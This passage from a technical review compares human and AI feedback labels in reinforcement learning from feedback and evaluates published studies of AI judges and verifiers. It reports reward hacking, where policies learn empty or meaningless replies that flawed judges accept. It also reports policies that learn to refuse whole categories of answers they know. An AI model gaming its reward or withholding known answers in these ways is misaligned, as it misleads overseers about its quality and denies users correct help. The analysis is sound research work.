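Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the SFT model, averaging 161 and 164 characters against 132. Adjusting for length cut their leads over the SFT model by about half, and the two leads remained about equal.

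A head-to-head result of 50% doesn't prove that two policies are equal, so its precision matters. The raters' agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was between 0.6 and 0.7, where 1 means identical rankings. For $m$ raters, the average correlation between two raters' rankings is

$$\frac{mW-1}{m-1}$$

which gives 0.40 to 0.55 here. If a third of the prompts went to summaries, the 2,000 or so ratings on them were worth about 1,000 independent judgments, and the 95% interval around 50% runs from about 47% to 53%. The real interval is probably wider, because the 2,000 prompts also had to cover the study's side experiments. It also leaves out the variation between training runs, which nobody can estimate from one policy per condition.

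On harmless dialogue, the AI arm led by 12 points, a statistically significant difference. But the measure doesn't count usefulness, so a policy that deflects more questions scores higher whether or not users would prefer it.

Lee and colleagues also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but left it out of the main results because neither human nor AI labels improved on the SFT model after an adjustment for length. The omission does not favor either arm, but it limits the main results to tasks on which both kinds of label had already been found to work.

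### What the two arms did not share

Both arms used the same prompts, answers, number of labels, starting policy, training algorithm and drift penalty, which is more than most later studies held constant. The arms differed in five other ways.

The labeler was much larger than the policy. PaLM 2 L agreed with the human label on 78.0% of summary pairs, compared with 62.7% for PaLM 2 XS. When the researchers used PaLM 2 XS as the labeler, the resulting policy beat the SFT model 68% of the time, compared with 71% with the large labeler (p = 0.07). They did not compare this policy directly with the human-label policy, which beat the SFT model 73% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 68% and 73% win rates imply that the policy trained with the smaller labeler would win about 44% of comparisons with the human-label policy, or 48% using the length-adjusted figures. A weaker labeler would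 therefore have moved the result slightly in favor of human labels.

The AI arm learned from graded labels, while the human arm learned only which answer won. Graded labels reduce the effect of a judge's position bias. When the researchers reversed the order of the summaries, PaLM 2 XS still preferred the same position on 56% of pairs. If it gives the summary listed first a probability of 0.9 in both orders, averaging the two passes gives each summary 0.5, and the reward model learns no preference from the pair. A hard label would have picked an arbitrary winner. Human raters also pick arbitrary winners on close pairs, but the human arm had no graded labels to reduce the effect. The researchers could have built some from the confidence ratings that OpenAI's raters had recorded on a numerical scale. They didn't test the effect of this difference, but it probably favors the AI arm.

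Lee and colleagues tuned the judge's prompt on human labels. They tried eleven prompts for summaries and kept the one that agreed best with people on a sample of 3,000 to 4,000 labeled pairs. Agreement rose only from 76.1% with the plainest prompt to 78.0% with the best, but when they trained a policy on each prompt's labels, raters preferred the policy from the better prompt 59% of the time. If that policy ties with one trained on human labels, the policy from the plain prompt should lose to the human-label policy by about 41 to 59 (42 to 58 after adjusting for length). Of the five differences, this is the only one with a measured effect large enough to turn the tie into a win for human labels.

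The 59-to-41 result may be partly due to chance. Replacing the labeler with one that agreed with people 15 points less often lowered the win rate against the SFT model by only 3 points, so it's surprising that a 1.9-point change in agreement would produce so large a gap. The researchers warn that they compared only two policies. If two training runs can differ by this much by chance, the finding that human and AI labels performed equally well is just as uncertain.

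The agreement figure also makes the judge look better than it is, because the sample of summaries contained only pairs on which the human rater had been confident. The researchers compared the judge's 78% with an estimate that human raters agree with each other 73–77% of the time in the same dataset. Unless that estimate also covers only the confident pairs, the judge was tested on easier pairs than the human raters were.

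The remaining two differences are the starting points of the reward models and the choice of checkpoint. For summaries, the two reward models started from different checkpoints, but the human one was 4.5 to 6.3 points more accurate when both used the same starting point, so this difference can't have mattered much. The dialogue reward models shared a starting point. A language model also helped choose the checkpoints, which probably favored the AI arm if it had any effect, since language models and people don't always rate the same checkpoint highest. But it chose among only four candidates, so the effect was probably small.

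Most of these differences favor the AI arm. For the matched-label question, the tie on summaries and helpfulness is therefore better treated as an upper bound for AI labels, and human labels may have been somewhat better. Prompt choice and a larger judge are legitimate parts of the as-available question, so the tie is sound evidence on that question for the judges of 2023.

Other parts of the design put the AI arm at a disadvantage. An AI label cost less than a tenth as much as a human one, yet the AI arm got no more labels. The cost estimate is rough because it compares GPT-4's price for 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens, doubled because each pair is labeled in both orders, with Google's price for having people read 304 words. The labeler in the experiment was PaLM 2. The AI arm also had to use a frozen reward model. When PaLM 2 XS graded each new summary directly, the policy beat the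 SFT model 74% of the time and beat the policy trained on the same labeler's frozen reward model 60% of the time (56% adjusted for length). On helpful dialogue, the directly graded policy beat the SFT model 66% of the time, even though the grader and the starting policy were the same checkpoint. On summaries, replacing the frozen reward model with direct grading thus made a larger difference than replacing human labels with AI labels.

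### More accurate reward models without better policies

Reward models trained on human labels predicted human preferences on new pairs more accurately than those trained on AI labels. Their accuracy was 79.3% versus 74.2% for summaries, 76.0% versus 67.8% for helpfulness, and 72.1% versus 69.7% for harmlessness. Yet the policies were equally good on two tasks, and the AI-label policy was better on the third, at least on the measure used.

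Part of the gap arises because the held-out labels came from the same raters as the training labels, as Lee and colleagues note. A reward model therefore scores higher if it learns those raters' habits as well as their judgment. If a habit decides one pair in ten, and the AI-label reward model guesses on those pairs, the human-label reward model gains 5 points, about the whole gap on summaries. The people who later judged the policies may not have shared the habit. Random mistakes in the held-out labels can't explain the gap, because they would shrink it. If 15% of the labels were flipped at random, a true difference in accuracy of 7.3 points would shrink to the observed 5.1.

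The accuracy test also used answers written by older models, whereas reinforcement learning depends on how the reward model ranks the policy's own new answers. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, not by how much. A reward model trained on graded labels may estimate the size of the differences better, and that size affects how strongly each answer changes the policy.

The researchers also measured four reward models for summaries in the same way. The win rates are for the policies trained with those reward models.

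| Labels behind the reward model | Accuracy on human labels | Wins against the SFT model | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 79.3% | 73% | 61% |
| PaLM 2 L, plain prompt | 77.9% | 63% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 L, detailed prompt with reasoning | 74.2% | 71% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |

Accuracy falls by 13 points from the top row to the bottom, while the adjusted win rates stay within 2 points of each other. In the two PaLM 2 L rows, raters preferred the policy trained with the less accurate reward model. So the mismatch between accuracy and policy quality also occurs with AI labels.

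The win rates also vary between evaluations. The paper reports second win rates of 67% (63% adjusted) for the detailed-prompt recipe and 74% (67% adjusted) for human labels. The adjusted rate for human labels changed by 6 points, more than any difference in the last column.

In medical research, a trial's assay sensitivity is its ability to detect a difference known to exist. A trial that can't tell a working drug from a placebo provides no evidence that a new drug is as good as the old one. Comparisons against the SFT model have little sensitivity, because they hardly separate a labeler that agrees with people 78% of the time from one that agrees 63% of the time. Head-to-head comparisons are more sensitive, as the 59% and 60% results show, so the 50% result between the human and AI arms is stronger evidence for a tie. A policy trained on random labels would have shown how much of the lead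 over the SFT model comes from informative labels.

The outputs suggested that human and AI labels teach different things. The human-label policy sometimes added plausible details that the post did not contain, such as an age for its author, while the AI-label policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences. When raters scored 70 examples blind for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the researchers found no significant difference, but a sample this small could have revealed only a large one.

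### When a model plays the human

Many studies of feedback use a model's choices in place of human labels. AlpacaFarm (Dubois et al., 2023) made this a standard method. Dubois and colleagues prompted commercial language models to choose between pairs of answers, and flipped a quarter of the choices at random to imitate disagreement between human raters. Several training methods ranked in nearly the same order on simulated labels as on human ones. This is a good reason to use simulation for choosing between training methods, but it doesn't make the two kinds of label interchangeable, because simulated labels could make every method perform a little worse, or give every model the same odd habit, without changing the ranking.

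Ivison and colleagues found a near-tie between AlpacaFarm's human and GPT-4 labels, but neither set changed the starting model's average by more than 0.6 points. The near-tie is therefore weak evidence about how human and AI labels compare when training on them improves the model.

More recent papers use stand-ins for human labelers without checking them against real people. Ackermann and colleagues used a reward model in place of human labelers in one experiment and GPT-4.1 nano as the labeler in another. Each labeler also judged the policies, so the two results can't serve as a comparison of human and AI labels.

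Roles are especially inconsistent in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, where the model that stood in for people depended on the experiment and not on how well the model matched people. Qwen3-30B played the human in the dialogue test described earlier, but it was the weak AI labeler in a later test on summaries, where gpt-oss-20b played the human. In two more experiments, Qwen3-1.7B both supplied the "human" labels and judged the policies.

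In the test with gpt-oss-20b, that model's labels matched Qwen3-30B's on 78% of pairs. At a low sampling temperature, a policy trained on pooled labels beat the reference summaries in 77.6% of comparisons, the corrected method in 79.0%, and a policy trained only on gpt-oss-20b's labels in 84.3%. But gpt-oss-20b also judged these comparisons, as Qwen3-30B did in the dialogue test, so its preferences may explain part of the 5-point gap between the corrected method and the policy trained only on its labels.

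The distance from the stand-in to real people is missing from all of these figures. Let $d_{JS}$ be the share of pairs on which the judge and the stand-in disagree, and $d_{SH}$ the share on which the stand-in and people disagree. When every label names one of two answers, the judge disagrees with people exactly where one of those disagreements occurs without the other, so

$$|d_{JS}-d_{SH}|\;\le\;d_{JH}\;\le\;d_{JS}+d_{SH}$$

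With $d_{JS}=22\%$, as in the gpt-oss-20b test, and an assumed $d_{SH}$ of 25%, the judge could disagree with people on between 3% and 47% of pairs. Even if the judge always agreed with the stand-in, it would agree with people only as often as the stand-in does.

The same paper's main tests, on summaries and dialogue, used human labels with some flipped at random. No AI judge supplied labels, but GPT-4o-mini judged the policies. On summaries at a high sampling temperature, the corrected method had a win rate of 63.9%, compared with 62.1% for a policy trained on all the true labels. The corrected method had worse labels, so its lead must come from chance, the evaluator, or some other effect of the method on training.

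Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, simulated careless people. Chatbot companies sometimes show users two replies and ask which they prefer, and some users click without reading. Cai and Li proposed drawing the replies from a stronger and a weaker model, so that a user's attentiveness shows in how often they pick the stronger one. If $\mu$ is the rate at which fully attentive users pick it and $\eta$ is a user's attentiveness, between 0 and 1, the user picks it with probability

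$$\tfrac12+\eta\,(\mu-\tfrac12)$$

With $\mu=0.98$, a user with an attentiveness of 0.98 picks the stronger model 97% of the time, or about 49 times out of 50. A user with an attentiveness of 0.2 picks it about 60% of the time, or about 30 times out of 50. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from these counts, and the developer drops the users with the lowest estimates.

Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 pairs each. A reward model made the users' choices when they were attentive, and a coin flip did otherwise. On prompts from UltraFeedback, dropping the least attentive fifth of the users raised the trained policy's win rate over the starting model from 63% to 67% in one setting and from 58% to 64% in another. Filtering did not raise the win rate when both replies came from the same model ($\mu = 0.5$), as the formula predicts.

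The simulated users match the method's assumptions perfectly because the careless ones choose between replies at random. A real careless user might always pick the longer reply. If the stronger model also writes longer replies, the algorithm would rate that user as highly attentive and keep the labels. The experiment shows that the filter works on random noise, but not how it handles the habits that bias human labels. It also has no AI-label arm, so it can't show whether filtered users are better labelers than a judge.

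### Mixed and routed labels

The simplest way to combine human and AI labels is to pool them. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model for summaries on pooled labels, and the resulting policy beat the SFT model in 71% of comparisons, compared with 74% for a policy trained with human labels alone. The difference was not significant, and raters had no preference between the two policies head to head (48%). They also suggest training on AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the improved policy's answers, or buying far more AI labels than human ones, but they tried neither. The second design would have tested the main practical advantage of AI labels, their low price.

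Pooling treats every label as equally reliable, while routing sends each pair to the labeler that suits it. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had a language model label all the pairs, then asked people to check only the doubtful ones.

1. A language model labels every pair, using a short description of the task, the user's principles and a few examples.
2. The researchers train a reward model on those labels, and compute for each pair the reward of the answer labeled better minus the reward of the other one.
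3. They sort the pairs by this difference. A large positive value means that the label fits the patterns the reward model found in the rest of the data, and a negative value means that the reward model contradicts the label it was trained on.
4. They keep the labels at the top of the list, reverse those at the very bottom without asking anyone, and send pairs from the low region just above those to human raters.
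5. They retrain the reward model on the kept and corrected pairs, and repeat.

For example, if the judge labels most pairs by accuracy but picks the longer summary in a few, the reward model learns to reward accuracy, and those few pairs rank at the bottom of the list. The method depends on the judge being right most of the time. If the judge favored longer summaries throughout, the reward model would learn that too, and the bad labels would rank at the top. To guard against this, the researchers ask people about a sample from the top of the list, amounting to under 0.1% of the data.

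Xu and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's dialogue data and on the Reddit summaries. They report that people needed to label only 6–7% of the pairs for the result to match a fully human-labeled dataset, and that policies trained with DPO on the routed data did better than policies trained on all the human labels. They also trained one arm on AI labels alone and another on a random mixture of human and AI labels. The random mixture is the right control for testing whether the choice of pairs matters.

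At the prices Lee and colleagues estimated, labeling 10,000 pairs this way would cost about $600 for the judge and $435 for 650 human labels, compared with $6,700 for human labels throughout. That saves money if the quality holds, but the human labels can't account for all of the quality. If the judge disagrees with people on 22% of pairs, as PaLM 2 L did on summaries, checking a random 6.5% of the pairs would correct only 1.4 percentage points of that. Even if every checked label were wrong, the checks would correct 6.5 points, leaving 15.5. The rest of the quality has to come from the automatic reversals, the choice of which pairs to keep, and the reward model's smoothing of the judge's errors.

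It's also odd that the routed labels beat the full human set, because they could at best equal it if the human labels were the standard. Either the human labels contain errors that the routing removed, or the evaluator's preferences differ from the raters'. Both are plausible, since raters agree on only about three quarters of the summary pairs, and the evaluator was an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which may favor an AI labeler's choices. The arms may also have trained on different pairs, because the method leaves out labels that it classifies as unreliable. Training a human-label arm on the same pairs that the routing kept would separate the effect of the filter from the effect of the labels, and using human evaluators would remove the doubt about the AI judge.

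Tao and Li's experiment is another hybrid because their small labelers had first trained on human labels, although the paper presented it as AI feedback. As in the routing study, a modest number of human labels was quite effective when a model extended them, but the evaluators in both studies were models.

### The studies side by side

The table applies the main items of the checklist to these studies. Sharma and colleagues' study is missing because it had no human arm. Only the first study combines human labels, labels from an AI judge not trained on them, matched pairs and human evaluators. Its weaknesses are the easiest to fix in a repeat, which could give both arms the same label format, set the judge's prompt beforehand and train several policies per arm.

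| Study | Source of the "human" labels | Source of the AI labels | Same pairs, same number of labels | Evaluator | Largest remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | People | PaLM 2 L | Yes | People | Judge's prompt tuned on human labels; graded labels in one arm only |
| Ivison and colleagues, AlpacaFarm data | People | GPT-4 | No; twice as many AI labels | Benchmarks | Neither set moved the average score much |
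| Tao and Li | Crowd workers | Small models trained on human labels; GPT-4 | Yes | Reward model; GPT-4 | Small labelers had learned from the human labels |
| Xu and colleagues | People | GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels in the routed arm | Same pool, then filtered | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Filter and label source change together |
| *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* | People in two tests, models in the others | Randomly flipped labels, or another model | Same pool | Mostly a language model, sometimes the "human" itself | No test of an AI judge against people |
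| Ackermann and colleagues | Reward model | GPT-4.1 nano, in a separate experiment | Not compared | The labeler itself | No human labels; evaluator changes with the source |
| Cai and Li | Reward model with coin-flip errors | None | No AI arm | Reward scores, win rates and benchmarks | Simulated errors fit the method's assumptions |

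## Published comparisons of AI judges and verifiers

AI judges and verifiers cost much less than human raters, so researchers can compare them over hundreds of training runs. Tasks with answer keys also let researchers measure the true reward directly. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two policies in 814 runs and varied little except the grader, which makes theirs the closest to a clean design among the published comparisons. They found that a judge can teach a policy to withhold a whole category of answers it knows, with little sign of this in its overall scores.

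### The same questions under different graders

The policies, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered short factual questions from memory or replied "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for an abstention, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. The standard run trained the policy with GRPO for 120 steps, with a fixed penalty on drift, on 750 questions from one of three public collections (TriviaQA, PopQA and NQ-open). Yue and Vance tested on about 750 other questions and always used the policy from the last step, so they did not have to choose a checkpoint.

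The verifier compared each answer with an answer key. Five open judges of 8 to 13 billion parameters were given only the question and the answer, and returned a probability that the answer was correct. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model, also judged without the key. In a further arm, one of the open judges, Qwen3.5-9B, was also given the reference answer. To measure the true reward, Yue and Vance recomputed the training reward on the new questions and scaled it from 0 to 100. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the answer key or if Sonnet accepted it when shown the reference. Crowd workers who hadn't seen any grader's verdict agreed with Sonnet's check on 93% of 189 answers.

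Averaged over both policies and all three collections, Sonnet's policies scored about 72 and the verifier's about 70. The entire lead came from NQ-open, where Sonnet's policies were 5.4 points ahead for both models. On the other two collections, the two graders' policies were level on average. The answer key for NQ-open rejected 37–39% of correct answers, compared with 4–13% on the other collections, so the judge's overall lead over the verifier mostly reflects one poor answer key. Sonnet also helped decide which answers counted as correct in this comparison, which may have favored its own policies.

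On NQ-open, four of the six Qwen runs trained with the answer key ended up answering "I don't know" to every question. The verifier's reported average of 55.1 leaves out these failed runs, and counting all six runs lowers it to 51.7.

Yue and Vance also trained policies with a grader that had no access to the correct answers. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the policy. If at least 20 agreed, the grader used that answer as the key, right or wrong. Otherwise it rewarded only abstention. This is close to the majority-reward arm that Gao proposed as a control. Policies trained this way scored 0.2 points below those trained with the real key, with a 95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. On PopQA, the real key raised the Qwen policy's score from 65.3 to 71.4, and its own majority vote raised it to 71.2. Nearly all of the verifier's apparent benefit therefore came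 from teaching the policy to abstain when its own samples disagreed.

The vote did worse in one case, by 3.4 points, for the Qwen policy on TriviaQA. That policy was overconfident, and its answers with 20 to 25 agreeing samples were right only 47% of the time. Graders that knew the answers did slightly better than the vote. Compared with training on the vote, the answer key added 0.4 points of corrected answers, Sonnet 0.8 and the judge with the reference 1.2.

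### Strictness

A judge that returns a probability needs a cutoff above which it accepts an answer, and a higher cutoff makes the judge stricter. The table shows how the Llama policy performed on PopQA when Yue and Vance changed the Qwen judge's cutoff. Before training, the policy scored 80.7.

| Grader | Untrained policy's answers accepted | Trained policy abstains | Wrong answers per 100 questions | True reward |
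|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | about 64% | 10% | 11 | 83.7 |
| Judge, default cutoff of 0.5 | 80% | 1% | 18 | 81.7 |
| Judge, cutoff matched to the key | 64% | 26% | 6 | 81.0 |
| Judge, stricter cutoff | 49% | 48% | 2 | 74.3 |
| Judge, strictest cutoff | 37% | 61% | under 1 | 69.0 |

The same judge trails the verifier by 2 points at one cutoff and by almost 15 at another. The cutoffs rank differently for the Qwen policy, which achieved 3% of the verifier's gain over the untrained model with the default cutoff and 84% when the judge accepted half of the answers. Two research groups that picked different cutoffs could reach opposite conclusions about the judge. An unmatched acceptance rate is a confound because it mixes how often a grader accepts answers with how well it tells right from wrong.

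The 0.5 reward for answering "I don't know" explains the pattern. At the default cutoff, the judge accepts 49% of Llama's wrong answers, so guessing earns about as much as abstaining, and the policy answers nearly everything. At the strictest cutoff, the judge accepts only 44% of the right answers, so even a correct answer earns less on average than abstaining.

Some rejections of right answers are unavoidable at a given strictness. If a share $\rho$ of the answers is right and the grader accepts a share $A$ of all answers, it must reject at least

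$$1-\frac{A}{\rho}$$

of the right ones whenever $A$ is smaller than $\rho$. About 83% of Llama's answers to the PopQA training questions were right. A grader that accepts 37% of the answers therefore has to reject at least 55% of the right ones, however much it knows. Comparing a strict judge with a lenient verifier mostly measures this cost.

Changing the judge's instructions worked less well than changing the cutoff. When instructed to accept only answers it was certain of, the Qwen judge still accepted 76% of the Llama policy's answers. Yue and Vance also kept the default cutoff and gave a reward of 0.85 for abstaining. This made policies abstain more, but with the judge, the Qwen policy still abstained only half as often as with the answer key and gave twice as many wrong answers.

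### Twelve verdicts

Matching strictness to the key removed much of the gap in the table, but did not ensure that the judge and the key rejected the same answers. Yue and Vance noticed that the judges doubted correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. They wrote a test of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in the training questions. Before training, the Llama policy correctly named the capitals of 187 former states and all 65 present-day states.

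At the strictest cutoff, four judges trained Llama policies that refused 89–98% of the former-state capitals they had known, but only 1–6% of the present-day ones. Policies trained with the answer key refused 2% of the former-state capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the Llama policies gave the right capital for 95% of those they had refused, so they hadn't forgotten them.

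Yue and Vance tested whether strictness alone could cause this by grading with the answer key but rejecting a share of the right answers at random. They compared each judge with the three control runs that abstained about equally often. At the strictest cutoff, the controls refused 50% of the questions about former-state capitals with Llama and 19% with Qwen, so strictness explains part of the loss. At the cutoff matched to the key, it explains almost none, since Llama policies trained with the Qwen and Mistral judges refused 42% and 38% of these questions and the controls refused 4–5%.

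The four judges made errors at nearly the same rates at the matched cutoff, as the table for the Llama policy shows.

| Judge | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | True reward of the policy | Former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 26% | 18% | 81.0 | 42% |
| Mistral | 28% | 18% | 81.9 | 38% |
| OLMo | 27% | 15% | 83.5 | 7% |
| Gemma | 28% | 24% | 82.5 | 3% |

The judges' overall accuracy works out at 73–75%, so measuring it before training would not have shown which judges would make the policy lose a category. The loss varied widely between runs. The policy refused 10% to 68% of the former-state capital questions across five runs with the Qwen judge, and 24% to 67% across five with the Mistral judge.

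To find the cause, Yue and Vance replaced the live judge with a fixed copy of the Qwen judge's verdicts on the 750 training questions at the matched cutoff. Those questions included twelve about former states that the Llama policy had answered correctly. Yue and Vance made two versions of the copy, one that accepted all twelve answers and one that rejected them, with no other differences. They trained three policies on each version. With the twelve accepted, the policies refused 0%, 1% and 13% of the unseen former-state capitals they had known, an average of 5%. With the twelve rejected, they refused 93%, 100% and 79%, an average of 90%.

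Another experiment used a copy of the Mistral judge's rejections at the strictest cutoff, with none, four, eight or all of the twelve answers rejected. The Llama policies refused 31%, 85%, 91% and 97% of the former-state capitals. The Qwen policies refused 15%, 41%, 81% and 76%, so their refusals stopped increasing after eight rejections. The number of rejections doesn't fully explain the refusals, since the OLMo and Mistral judges each rejected five of the twelve answers at the matched cutoff, yet their policies refused 7% and 38%.

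### Why the usual measures missed it

In the experiment with the copied Qwen verdicts, the policies that had lost the category abstained on 6% of the ordinary test questions, and the other policies abstained on 8%. Someone watching the abstention rate would have had no reason to suspect the policies that had lost the category.

The ordinary test contained only 11 former-state capitals that the Llama policy knew. Refusing a question it would have answered correctly reduces the reward by half a point, so refusing all 11 lowers the average over 750 questions by 0.7 on the 100-point scale. By the answer key, the policies scored 74.1 with the twelve answers accepted and 71.4 with them rejected. Yue and Vance had expected a difference of at most 1.5 points. The lost capitals can directly account for about a quarter of the fall, and the rest may reflect chance or other changes in the policy. A careful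 reader of the rewards might have noticed that something was wrong, but not which answers had disappeared.

At the strictest cutoff, the problem was harder to see in the averages. Over all three collections, the judges' policies refused 25.5 known answers per 100 questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections at the same abstention rate. Training on the judges shifted refusals toward the kinds of question they doubted and away from others. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges doubted the same answers. Policies trained on the vote refused 95% of the former-state capitals with Llama and 85% with Qwen.

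Yue and Vance counted the judges' rejections in the training data and predicted that policies would stop answering questions about which country a place is in, as well as questions about capitals. They tested this on new country questions that the untrained Llama policy had almost always answered correctly. The policies trained with strict judges refused 83% of these questions, compared with 42% for the random-rejection controls and 3% for policies trained with the answer key.

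This study satisfies more of the checklist than any of the comparisons with human labels. Both arms use the same starting model, questions, algorithm and training length, and the main measurements cover two model families. But many conditions have only two runs, and 324 of the 750 PopQA test questions closely resemble a training question. The finding that policies otherwise keep their own answers depends on the penalty for drift. Without it, between 22% and 94% of the answers on new questions changed. The experiment also covers only short answers. Yue and Vance tried to test for the same effect in open-ended requests but couldn't, because the judges' mistaken rejections didn't cluster in categories.

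### Seven flawed verifiers and an exact one

Even an answer key can be wrong, as NQ-open showed. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using a task whose true reward a program can compute exactly. In this task, access rules allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can check them all and list which features each decision depended on.

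The policy explains a decision and cites the features behind it. Its reward combines precision $P$, the share of the cited features that mattered, with recall $R$, the share of a sufficient set of reasons that it cited:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An explanation that cites eight features when only three mattered has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.375, so it scores 0.55. The exact reward also subtracts points for excessive length and for a wrong decision.

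Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 150 steps on this reward and on each of seven kinds of flawed reward, starting each run from the same SFT model. The exact program scored every answer in the background. The SFT model scored 0.731 on 96 test cases from rule sets it had not seen. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two seeds.

| Training reward | Flaw | True reward after training |
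|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outdated rules | One access rule is missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| AI judge | A language model reads which features the explanation cites | 0.865 |
| Coarse categories | Some features are indistinguishable | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Random noise, 5% | Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Random noise, 15% | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
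| Random noise, 30% | Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Recall only | Gives no penalty for irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | Checks that the cited features are enough, however many there are | 0.667, 0.639 |

The AI judge did about as well as the exact reward, but this is weak evidence for AI judges in general. The result comes from one training run, and the two runs with the exact reward differ from each other by 0.067. The judge's task was also easy, because it only had to identify which features an explanation cited, while the program supplied the right reasons. That is closer to grading with an answer key than to deciding what makes a good explanation.

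Before training, the researchers measured each reward's selection error, the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. The outcome-only reward had the highest selection error, 0.504, which is no better than guessing, but the sufficiency reward, with an error of 0.208, harmed the policy more. The recall-only reward and the reward with 15% noise had similar errors, 0.132 and 0.143, and both lowered the policy's true reward by about 0.2. Over training, however, the recall-only policy went from citing 6.1 features per explanation to citing 7.4, while the first of the noise policies went from 5.8 to 4.3.

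To predict the damage, Arunkumar and colleagues multiplied the selection error $s$ by the share $u$ of training steps that produced an update:

$$\text{damage}\approx\beta\,s\,u$$

The coefficient $\beta$ was 1.81 for rewards that overrate answers on average and 0.77 for those that underrate them. With $s=0.1$ and half the steps producing updates, the formula predicts losses of 0.09 and 0.04 respectively. An overgenerous reward does more harm if the policy can find the behavior the reward overrates, whereas a harsh one mostly wastes training. The outcome-only reward gave no signal in 137 of 150 steps because every answer soon earned full marks, so it produced almost no updates.

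These coefficients come from one set of runs, and a second implementation did not reproduce them. The sufficiency reward did harm in all ten runs on that implementation, which covered two models and various settings. However, the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and the coefficients fell to 0.565 and 0.175. Five planned attempts to explain the difference failed. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which flaws are harmful than of how much harm they do, and a published gap between a judge and a verifier may be equally specific to its training setup.

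### Equal numbers of errors, different policies

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, held the number of verifier errors fixed and varied how they were spread over the prompts. Their policy was a transformer with 101,706 parameters that learned to multiply single digits. The task had 64 prompts and 100 possible answers, so they could compute the probability of every answer at every step. For each prompt, the verifier accepted the right product and one wrong answer.

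In theory, training with a drift penalty should not make wrongly accepted answers more common relative to right ones. Both earn the same reward, so their probabilities should rise by the same factor. If the policy gave the right answer eight times as often before training, it would still do so afterwards. Real training departs from this because the policy uses the same parameters for every prompt. An update that makes an answer more likely on one prompt tends to make it more likely on others, while training on prompts where the answer is rejected makes it less likely.

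The experiment confirmed this. Before training, about 13% of the answers the verifier accepted were wrong. When the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each prompt, training lowered that share to 2.5%, and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When it accepted the same wrong answer for every prompt, the share after training was 16.0% and true accuracy was 84.0%. These are averages over ten seeds, whose shares ranged from 2% to 56%. The effect disappeared when each prompt had a separate copy of the model.

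The researchers then compared two corrections to a verifier that accepted both kinds of error. One removed the wrong answer shared by all prompts, and the other removed the same number of errors from the wrong answers that differed by prompt. The policy's true accuracy was 98.7% with the shared error removed and 90.9% with the prompt-specific errors removed. At three times the learning rate, the gap grew from 8 points to 38, and the shared-error correction was better in nine of ten seeds. The verifier's own reward stayed at 0.973 or above in all these conditions, so the training curves would not have shown the difference.

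The experiment used planted errors and a policy far smaller than a language model, so the 8 and 38 points are weak evidence of how large the gap would be in practice. The pattern matches the one in Yue and Vance's larger experiment. When one of their judges wrongly accepted an answer, the policy mostly memorized it for that question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. When rejections fell on a recognizable kind of question, the effect spread to all questions of that kind.

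Which judge errors matter also depends on what the policy tends to write. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied judges that saw the reference answer to a maths problem but sometimes accepted an empty or meaningless reply. It measured how often the policy produced each type of bad reply before training, and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying these two rates by the number of answers per step gives the type's exposure, the expected number of undeserved rewards per step. As an invented example, suppose a step has 256 answers. A type that makes up 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1, while one that makes up 1% and fools the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3, so the policy should learn the first type sooner.

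The 36 main experiments used seven judges and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. In the 12 runs where the policy learned to exploit the judge, the type of bad reply it exploited first always had the highest exposure, but it was the type that fooled the judge most often in only 6. One judge was 97.9% accurate on a fixed test and another was 93.3% accurate, but on hard problems policies exploited the first in all three seeds and the second in only one. Judge accuracy measured before training was worse than guessing at predicting which types of bad reply a policy would exploit.

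The results also depended on problem difficulty, because policies exploited judges only on hard problems. On those problems, a bad reply that the judge accepts is often the only rewarded answer in its group, so training reinforces it strongly. A comparison on easy problems alone would have made every judge look safe.

In these experiments, the researchers planted the bad replies by mixing them into the SFT data. The unmodified model produced such replies in only 19 of about 175,000 answers, and control policies without planted replies did not exploit the judge within 300 steps. The study therefore shows which errors a policy finds once it has started to make them, but not how often ordinary training leads to this. This also means two studies of the same judge can disagree because their starting policies behaved differently.

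### What the training record cannot show

These researchers could all see the damage because they measured correctness independently of the training reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that such a measure is necessary. It considers a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so the probability of a correct answer is $p(1-q)$. Suppose training raises $p$ from 0.50 to 0.60 and $q$ from 0.10 to 0.30. The reward rises by 10 points, while the share of correct answers falls from 45% to 42%. In general, correctness falls when the loss from a higher $q$ outweighs the gain from a higher $p$.

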